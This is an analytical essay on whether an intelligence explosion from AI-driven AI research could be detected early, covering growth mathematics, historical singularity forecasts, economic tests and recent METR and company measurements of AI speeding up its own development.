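METR publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster, but Ord compares them to the time between failures.

In a simple model, a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, and its rate of mistakes falls steadily from one version to the next.

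| Fatal mistakes per hour of work | Time horizon | Growth since the last version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 hours | |
| 0.4 | 1.7 hours | 25 per cent |
| 0.3 | 2.3 hours | 33 per cent |
| 0.2 | 3.5 hours | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 | 6.9 hours | 100 per cent |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The left-hand column improves by the same amount at each step, while the time horizon grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite. Real systems may not fail in this way, but the example shows that time horizons can rise super-exponentially without machines improving machines or any acceleration in the underlying research.

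The time horizon has one advantage over Elo, which is that hours have a true zero, so "twice as long" has a plain meaning. If the horizon goes from one hour to eight, people can give a model a day's work of the kind METR tests, with an even chance of success. That is useful evidence about how much research machines could take over.

The time horizon is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the tasks are routine professional work on a computer. According to Ord, a system with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples or over time. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power. The tasks also take humans at most 16 hours, and Forethought notes that METR says the current version can't be used to estimate longer horizons. So even if a time horizon were heading for infinity, nobody could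 observe it with these tasks.

### How much is an artefact of scale

Some versions of the hypothesis measure time instead of intelligence, so they mostly don't depend on the intelligence scale. For example, a fixed tenfold speed-up means that each level of capability arrives in a tenth of the time. The factor is still ten if we replace the measure of capability with its logarithm, or with any other scale that ranks the systems in the same order, so we don't need to know how much more intelligent the later systems are.

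It is hard to know when a system would have arrived without AI's help. People usually estimate this by extending a trend, so the answer again depends on the scale. Suppose a benchmark score has risen from 50 to 60 to 70 per cent in successive years. If the score keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 90 per cent in two more years. If instead the odds of a right answer keep growing at their recent rate of about 53 per cent a year, it will take a little over three years. A system that scores 90 per cent after one year would therefore represent a twofold speed-up on the first forecast and more than a threefold one on the second.

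People who measure intelligence on different scales can agree more easily about a sudden change in the speed of progress than about a gradual one. If research becomes ten times faster overnight, the curve becomes ten times steeper at that point on every smooth scale, because converting from one scale to another multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same factor. A gradual acceleration has no such jump in slope, and a different scale may turn it into a straight line.

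The weakest and strongest claims depend least on the scale. The weakest, a fixed speed-up, is about dates, and the strongest, singular growth, remains singular when one measure is replaced by a similar one. The claims in between, that the rate keeps rising and that intelligence grows a thousandfold, depend heavily on the scale. For example, a thousandfold gain in the odds at chess is a gain of 1,200 Elo points, and the facts about chess don't determine whether to describe it as three orders of magnitude or as a few years of good progress.

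Thorstad and the defenders he criticises argue mostly about these middle claims. Their dispute has a factual answer only once they choose a measure, and the answer matters only if that measure is relevant to designing machines. One candidate is how many times faster researchers build the next system with the current one's help. This is a ratio of two lengths of time, so it has a real zero and doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but someone would still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without that help.

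## Whether early observations could reveal an explosion

People who agree on how to measure capability can still disagree about whether it is exploding, partly because they define "explosion" differently. Some reserve the word for growth that heads towards infinity, while others use it for any growth whose rate keeps rising or, in a weaker sense, for a large speed-up. These kinds of growth lead to different futures, so people who want to prepare need to know early which kind is happening.

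### Two curves that start alike

Suppose a capability starts at 1. One forecaster expects it to grow by 12 per cent a year, reaching 1.12^t after t years. Another expects hyperbolic growth with r = 2 and k = 0.1, which gives 1/(1 − t/10).

| Year | 1.12^t | 1/(1 − t/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 10 |
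| 10 | 3.1 | Infinite |

Up to year 3 the curves differ by less than 2 per cent. Perfect measurements could still tell them apart in that time, because the hyperbola grows by 11.1, 12.5 and 14.3 per cent in its first three years, while the exponential grows by 12 per cent each year. But an error of 2 per cent in one year's figure changes that year's growth by about two percentage points, which is enough to hide the pattern. If the error is 20 per cent, the difference between the curves stays within it until the second half of year 6, when the hyperbola is less than four and a half years from becoming infinite.

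A singularity can be even harder to see coming if people do most of the work at first. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) models a world in which people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each addition makes computers faster by a constant factor. Suppose that people alone would double computer speed every two years. Eleven and a half years before computer speed becomes infinite in the model, computers are 2 per cent faster than people alone would have made them. Three years before, they are about 55 per cent faster. Moravec thought his assumption about speed was too optimistic, but found that several weaker ones also led to a singularity.

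### When growth reaches infinity

We can write any growth of this kind as dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A. At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the time the whole climb takes:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, growth is singular and capability becomes infinite at time t*. If the total is infinite, capability eventually passes every level but never becomes infinite. In the Forethought paper, Toby Ord calls the requirement that the total be finite the blow-up condition. He adds that f(A) must stay above zero at every level, since growth would otherwise stop.

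For the hyperbola in the table, f(A) is A²/10, and the integral of 1/f(A) from 1 to infinity is exactly 10 years. For exponential growth, f(A) is kA, so the time needed to grow from 1 to A is ln(A)/k, which has no upper limit.

The same method shows why the earlier example dA/dt = A log A is super-exponential without being singular. A has to start above 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The relative growth rate is log A, which eventually exceeds any constant, so the growth is super-exponential. To find the time it takes, let u = log A. Then du = dA/A, and dA/(A log A) becomes du/u, whose integral is log u. The time needed to reach level A is therefore:

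t = log(log A) − log(log A₀)

This increases very slowly as A rises but has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. Solving for A gives A₀ raised to the power e^t, which is doubly exponential growth.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) replaces log A with 1 + log A in the equation, so that A can start at 1. With this factor to the first power, growth is doubly exponential. Squaring the factor brings back the singularity, and A becomes infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.1, A is 1.11 in the first version and 1.12 in the second. At t = 0.9, it is 4.3 in the first and about 8,100 in the second.

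Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil used a similar argument, and preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the range of equations between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it. The range is much wider when improvement comes in steps.

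### Why the length of each cycle matters

Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't help build its successor until somebody has trained it. This delay can keep growth finite. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one year. If a gain of A² instead arrives once a year, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. A grows enormously but never becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps come before any date and each adds a finite amount.

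Singular growth would reach infinity by a certain date, so the loop would have to run infinitely many times before then. This is possible only if the generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever shorter parts.

Cycles can shrink towards zero length without infinitely many of them fitting into a finite period. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though about 12,400 cycles fit into the first ten years. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, all of the infinitely many cycles fit into about 101 years.

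Ord compares two loops with these generation times. In the loop with slightly longer cycles, each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In the other loop, the nth cycle adds 1/n to A. After a million cycles and thirteen and a half years, A has gained about 14, but it becomes infinite around year 101. Someone judging by the first ten years would wrongly expect the first loop, rather than the second, to become infinite.

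Doubling times can mislead in the same way, because they combine the length of a cycle with the size of its gain. In the example with yearly gains of A², the doubling time falls from a year to about five weeks by the fifth cycle, although every cycle takes exactly a year. Kurzweil writes in *SingularityisNear Appendix* that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year when he was writing. If his data are right, growth was faster than exponential over that period, but the data don't show whether the underlying cycle was getting shorter or how short it could become.

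### Solomonoff's example and a three-month floor

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) models what happens when machines as capable as human computer scientists join the work of making computers cheaper. Computing costs halve every four years when people do this work alone, and the halving time is inversely proportional to the size of the combined workforce. By his figures, the workforce becomes infinite after 4.6 years if the yearly budget would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human field. With a hundredth of that budget, it takes 21.5 years, less than five times as long. He didn't expect an infinite workforce, and wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down. But he thought a hundredfold increase within about 11 years was very likely with a budget between those two.

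Ord gives a simpler version. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The digital researchers run on these computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. The cycle lengths are the same as in Chalmers's speed example, so infinitely many cycles again fit into four years.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips.

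| Doublings completed | Speed, compared with the start | Years elapsed with no floor | Years elapsed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | About a million | Just under 4 | 7.75 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 4 | Never |

From year 3.75 onwards, the loop with the floor grows exponentially, at sixteenfold a year, because each three-month cycle still doubles the speed. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the multiple kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential but would never become infinite in a finite time.

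Any real loop seems very likely to have a minimum delay, which depends on what the loop has to change. *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the shortest delays in software, where developers have to train new models, and the longest in chip production, where companies have to build factories. Ord's examples range from seconds, for rewriting the program that organises a model's work, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they leave most of the system unchanged.

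He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Growth starts as an exponential at human speed, then becomes super-exponential while AI takes over the research and cycles get shorter. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it levels off when improvements run out. Someone who took measurements only during the second phase could easily mistake it for the start of a singularity.

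### What measurements over a limited range can show

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about early measurements. They propose that companies track the elasticity of improvement, which is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the elasticity is r. They prove that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if its speed of improvement is always at least a positive constant times capability raised to a fixed power above 1. They conclude that companies can test for runaway growth by estimating the elasticity from their own records.

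The proof is sound, but it requires the inequality to hold at every level up to infinity, and a company's records cover only the levels its systems have already reached. The scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend measures how close a system's errors are to the lowest possible level, so capability on that scale has a finite maximum.

The elasticity can even point the wrong way over a very wide range, as these three equations show.

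| Equation | Elasticity at A = 10 | At A = 1,000 | At A = 1,000,000 | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A log A | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.07 | No |
| dA/dt = A^1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| dA/dt = A(log A)² | 1.87 | 1.29 | 1.14 | Yes |

The first equation has a higher elasticity than the second until A reaches about 22,000, but only the second is singular. The trend in elasticity doesn't show whether an equation is singular either, since it falls towards 1 in both the first equation, which is not singular, and the third, which is.

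Growth can also change character at a level that nobody has reached yet. Suppose that a capability C starts at 1 and grows at a speed of kC^r per year. With r at 2 and k at 0.1, it follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10), which reaches 10 after nine years and becomes infinite at year 10. If its percentage growth rate instead stays constant after year 9, capability is only 27 at year 10, even though every earlier measurement gave an r of 2. An explosion can also follow a period of falling percentage growth. With r at 0.5 and k at 0.1, percentage growth falls throughout the 43 years that capability takes to go from 1 to 10. If r then rises to 2 with no jump in speed, capability becomes infinite around year 75.

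*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one way self-feeding growth could stop. It compares how strongly AI's gains feed back into research with how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Growth amplifies itself while the ratio of the first to the second is above 1. In a simple case where feedback is constant and capability can't exceed 100, a ratio that starts at 5 falls to 2.5 when capability reaches 50 and to 1 when it reaches 80. A new scientific idea could raise the limit, so a researcher who measures a ratio of 2.5 knows that growth is amplifying itself now but not how long this will last.

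Ord argues that nobody can confirm or rule out singular growth from measured returns without strong assumptions about the form of the function. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for singular growth and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against it.

The assumed mathematical form can determine the answer before anyone looks at the data. Sandberg describes a formula that the astronomer Gerald Hawkins based on the dates of five great shifts in human thought, and which converges on 2053. Because each gap in the formula is a quarter of the one before, it would have given a final date whichever five dates he had used. Sandberg also reports that Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world economic output with three exponential phases, in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and that a hyperbola fitted worse. That is evidence about past growth, but even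 a record this long doesn't show whether a fourth phase will come or what form it would take.

### Whether this makes the hypothesis untestable

These results apply to singular growth because it is defined in terms of infinity. The claim that each doubling will come sooner than the last until capability has risen a thousandfold can still be refuted, because it covers only about ten doublings.

Evidence can also bear on singular growth. If any necessary step in the loop has a minimum duration, literal singular growth is impossible, however fast growth looks. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, so we can doubt literal singular growth without waiting to see how growth continues.

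The part that early data can't settle may also matter least in practice. Solomonoff's loop has the same history for 3.75 years with or without the three-month floor, and the floor delays the thousandfold mark by only fifteen months. A government would face almost the same emergency in both cases.

Timing is a more serious problem. The hyperbola in the opening example takes five years to double and nine years to reach 10, then rises from 10 to 1,000 in the last year. Someone who had forecast a thousandfold rise would be proved right, but most of the evidence would arrive too late to act on. So early decisions have to rest partly on judgement about how the loop works. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord judges that self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, though he still finds one credible.

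### What people could still observe

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures would be more useful if companies broke them down by stage. Suppose a cycle consists of eight months of research and four months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle falls from 12 months to 4.8. Faster research alone cannot bring the cycle below four months, but an observer who sees only the totals might expect the next fall to be just as steep.

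Changes in returns are also informative, though they can't prove that growth is singular. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would never become infinite. In his smooth version of this pattern, the elasticity falls from 1.7 when the measure has doubled to 1.07 when it has grown a thousandfold. Under hyperbolic growth the elasticity would stay constant, so a steady fall would be evidence against hyperbolic growth specifically.

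Experiments could show how much the feedback loop contributes to progress. *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had to use computers from 1998. The essay leaves the question unanswered, but says it would be a mistake to expect progress to fall all the way back to its 1998 rate. An AI company could run a similar experiment by giving some research teams last year's models and others the newest ones. This would separate the effect of better AI from that of more staff and money, which a growth curve alone can't do. However, it would measure only the effect of models that already exist.

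Forecasters can also commit to a form of growth before the data arrive. *New report*, which announced Yudkowsky's work on returns to cognitive reinvestment, proposed turning theories of the explosion into explicit models and stating how each relates to historical experience, so that evidence could eliminate some of them. The two forecasters in the opening example could do this by publishing their curves and the measurement error they expect. If that error is 5 per cent, a reading of 2.0 in year 5 counts strongly against steady growth of 12 per cent. Publishing in advance also guards against a bias Sandberg describes, in which people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one.

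## What the tests made so far have found

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot wrote in *Doomsday* (1960) that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". That date has passed, and the population is roughly 8 billion. The forecast was about people rather than machines, but few other predicted singularities have had a date that could be checked. Later tests have looked at the economy, the returns to AI research and the pace of progress inside AI companies.

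### The population forecast of 1960

Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that von Foerster's group collected 24 published estimates of world population, for dates between 0 and 1958 AD, and fitted an equation of the form dA/dt = kA^r. The best fit had r at about 2. Population is then inversely proportional to the time left before the final date, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. Such a curve, passing through 2.7 billion in 1960, gives these figures.

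| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1975 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26 | 7.8 |

For decades, world population stayed above the forecast curve. Umpleby, who lists the published checks on the forecast, titled his own 1987 contribution "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the final date. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the drop below the curve to around 2000. The model had therefore passed more than thirty years of tests on new data before it failed, and twenty years later its forecast was too high by a factor of more than three.

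In 1960, Time magazine listed the conditions von Foerster attached to his forecast. Humanity had to avoid disasters such as nuclear war, build a cooperative world society, find an unlimited food supply and keep growing at an ever faster rate. The last condition contains most of the forecast, because any population that stays on the curve becomes infinite when the curve does. The conditional forecast is therefore close to a mathematical truth, and no census could refute it. The factual claim that population would stay on the curve was false.

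The data had never fixed the date very firmly either. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

If 26 billion people had been alive in 2020, demographers would have had to take hyperbolic growth seriously, even though they knew the population couldn't become infinite. The actual population was far smaller, which should worry anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion by extending a fitted curve. It matters much less for arguments like Good's, which rest on what machines could do once they design machines.

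### Nordhaus's six signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like on the way to a singularity and checked whether ours looks like that, rather than extending a curve to predict a date. He defines a singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply, which doesn't require machines to design other machines.

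The most important factor in his model is how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical run, in which labour is constant and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution is 1.25, which means that if capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25 per cent more of it relative to labour. Firms therefore spend a larger share of their money on capital as it gets cheaper. The 10 per cent yearly improvement then applies to a growing share of the economy, so growth accelerates even though innovation does not speed up. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share would shrink and the fixed supply of labour would hold growth back.

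The model predicts six signs.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Growth was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent | It was rising, but slowly |
| Capital goods fall in price faster and faster | No acceleration |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It did not |
| Information technology makes up more and more of all capital | Its share was rising, but slowly |
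| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth was slowing |

Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected because the best estimates have the opposite sign. A forum summary of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, gives Nordhaus's verdict as "not before 2100".

These tests are better at detecting a slow build-up than a sudden one. Anyone who expected computing to transform the economy gradually should have lost some confidence. But an explosion that starts inside a few AI companies could begin while all six signs are still negative, so its proponents had little reason to change their minds. Six positive results wouldn't have proved an explosion either, since cheap machines can take over a growing share of the economy without improving themselves. All versions of the paper also predate the AI systems that now do part of AI research, so the tests should be repeated.

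### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

Other economists have applied the same kind of analysis to AI research itself. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for estimating how research effort turns into new ideas, and applied them to the history of several kinds of software. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took their estimates from this survey. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it among studies that found that progress in software doesn't accelerate if the amount of research labour stays the same. This agrees with the record in semiconductors and agriculture. Few people would have expected otherwise, because even most proponents of an intelligence explosion expect acceleration only once machines add to the labour.

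A software-only explosion also requires AI researchers to achieve more with the chips they already have. Researchers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a thousand times as many researchers may end up waiting for the same machines. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The table assumes that the two start out equally important and that only labour increases.

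| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in total research effort from a thousandfold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as the relative prices of the two changed. In their basic model, labour and computing power are substitutes, which favours an explosion. In a second model, which accounts for experiments needing more computing power as the best AI systems grow, the two are complements, and a shortage of chips would hold research back. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

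A clear result would have changed people's minds, because an elasticity near zero would be strong evidence for Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and one well above 1 would remove a main objection to a software-only explosion. The split result still suggests that companies could usefully investigate how much researchers can learn about the largest systems from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

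### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and his eight co-authors then estimate the strength of the whole loop. They avoid the ambiguous term "recursive self-improvement" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. They test for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems alone make progress speed up while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. In this report's terms, that means r is above 1, at least for now.

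They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The loop has three steps:

- One more ECI point makes research more productive by some percentage. This is the number they want to know.
- Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient.
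- A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, if better algorithms help as much as extra computing power does.

The loop sustains itself only if each point gained leads to at least one more. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent, because 15.4 times 0.065 is 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

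To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that the company's latest model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.56 more, then 0.32, then 0.18, which matches the shrinking gains Chalmers described, and the total never passes 2.3 points.

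The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists several estimates. The next table repeats the calculation for each estimate, again with research effort tripling every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort that one ECI point must bring |
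|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training, for the largest models | 18 per cent |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | Initial training | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13 per cent |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7 per cent |

Under the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself if staff really were four times as productive. If they were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, which is too low in every row for the loop to sustain itself.

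The average of 9 per cent may also hide a recent rise. If AI didn't help at all over the first eight points and produced the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the average would be the same, but the recent figure would be 19 per cent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they describe the feedback as "not currently strong enough" rather than permanently weak. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

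So neither side had to change its view. A return clearly above 15 per cent would have been hard for critics to explain, since it would show that the loop was more than making up for the growing difficulty of research. With a return below 15 per cent, proponents can still expect it to rise. But their prediction is more specific than Good's, because it now requires the return to pass a particular value. If the return stays below 15 per cent over the next ten or twenty points, their position will look much weaker.

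### An experiment with agents

The same paper reports a more direct test, which METR published in July 2026. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply. Their returns then fell much faster than people's, and progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

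Cunningham compares this to picking apples. The agents quickly take the fruit they can reach, and more picking doesn't help them reach the higher branches. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit, since software that already runs at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. AI research could therefore speed up for a while and then slow down when the easy improvements run out.

If the agents had kept finding improvements with the same effort, critics would have lost a good piece of evidence for diminishing returns. But that evidence comes from one task and a single run, and newer agents may get further before they stop making progress. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether that stopping point is rising, and how fast.

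### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the other numbers come from the companies that build the systems. All the figures in the next table are self-reported, and the two on code come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Result | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
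| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1 per cent in February 2026, 26 per cent in August | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing power that internal coding models use | Rose a hundredfold in six months | OpenAI |
| Research tasks of under 15 minutes that models complete without human help | 86 per cent | OpenAI |

The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is the most striking, and Anthropic says it made the ratings with its own models. The index has no cases of AI doing research tasks fully autonomously.

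These figures mostly measure how much work people hand over, not how fast the work goes. If Claude took over 26 per cent of the tasks and did them no faster than people, research would continue at its old pace. Even if those tasks took no time, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming that the tasks followed one another and nothing else changed. A critic of the intelligence explosion could therefore accept a share of 26 per cent, or even 100 per cent, without contradiction. If the index had stayed near 1 per cent, though, people who expect machines to take over AI research soon would have had to explain why.

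### Naam's objection

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that machines are much further from doing research alone than benchmarks suggest. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has an 80 per cent chance of completing a coding task that takes a person three hours. On OpenAI's real research tasks, models working without help reached that success rate only for tasks about 15 minutes long. The July result was close to the average for the first seven months of the year, although the models had improved.

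Naam also converts ECI scores into task lengths, using Epoch's rule of thumb that five points double the length. This gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the research figure. The forecast scenario *AI 2027* had predicted about 11 hours by July 2026, 44 times the research figure. Naam admits that the tasks differ, so the ratios are rough. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate flat even as the models improve. Still, anyone who infers from benchmarks that AI will soon run a laboratory has to explain why it needs help with 15-minute tasks.

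Naam concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. How much AI is assumed to help with research could explain most of this gap. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI had raised research effort by a factor of four over those 16 points. In their formula, a loop that is five to ten times too weak corresponds to a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. A 2026 METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is closer to the factor implied by Naam's conclusion than to four.

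Naam writes that he could be wrong, as earlier forecasters who underestimated AI progress were, and that better data or a conceptual breakthrough would change his picture. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes how the argument continued in the autumn. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last, and they think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to such doubts by comparing AI research to mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later, he says, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If research ability improves in the same way, a flat result on short tasks in July is weak evidence about the following year.

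### The twofold threshold

The claim that AI speeds up progress by a fixed factor is one of the more modest claims, and it has the best recent data. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", defined as a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, says the threshold had not been reached. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later card, for Haiku 5.5, estimated about 1.7 times.

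On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

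Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds several of METR's reservations. Once other sources of error are included, the speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

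Other people can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It also criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

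Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold now depends partly on what the threshold's words mean. The estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, its confidence interval includes 2, and a year or less of faster progress may or may not count as "sustained". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has crossed it. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Unlike most definitions of an explosion, the threshold is exact enough for people to argue about numbers, but it would have been easier to apply if Anthropic had also specified the period and the margin of error.

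This test did lead many people to conclude that powerful AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because he had expected a similar result. If METR had found no speed-up, people who expect full automation of AI research within a year or two would have had to explain why so much help from AI made no difference.

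The result is weaker evidence for the stronger claims, which require the pace to keep rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* warns that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. Cunningham and colleagues' condition also concerns what would happen with outside inputs held constant, which METR didn't observe because Anthropic's chips and staff were still increasing during the year.

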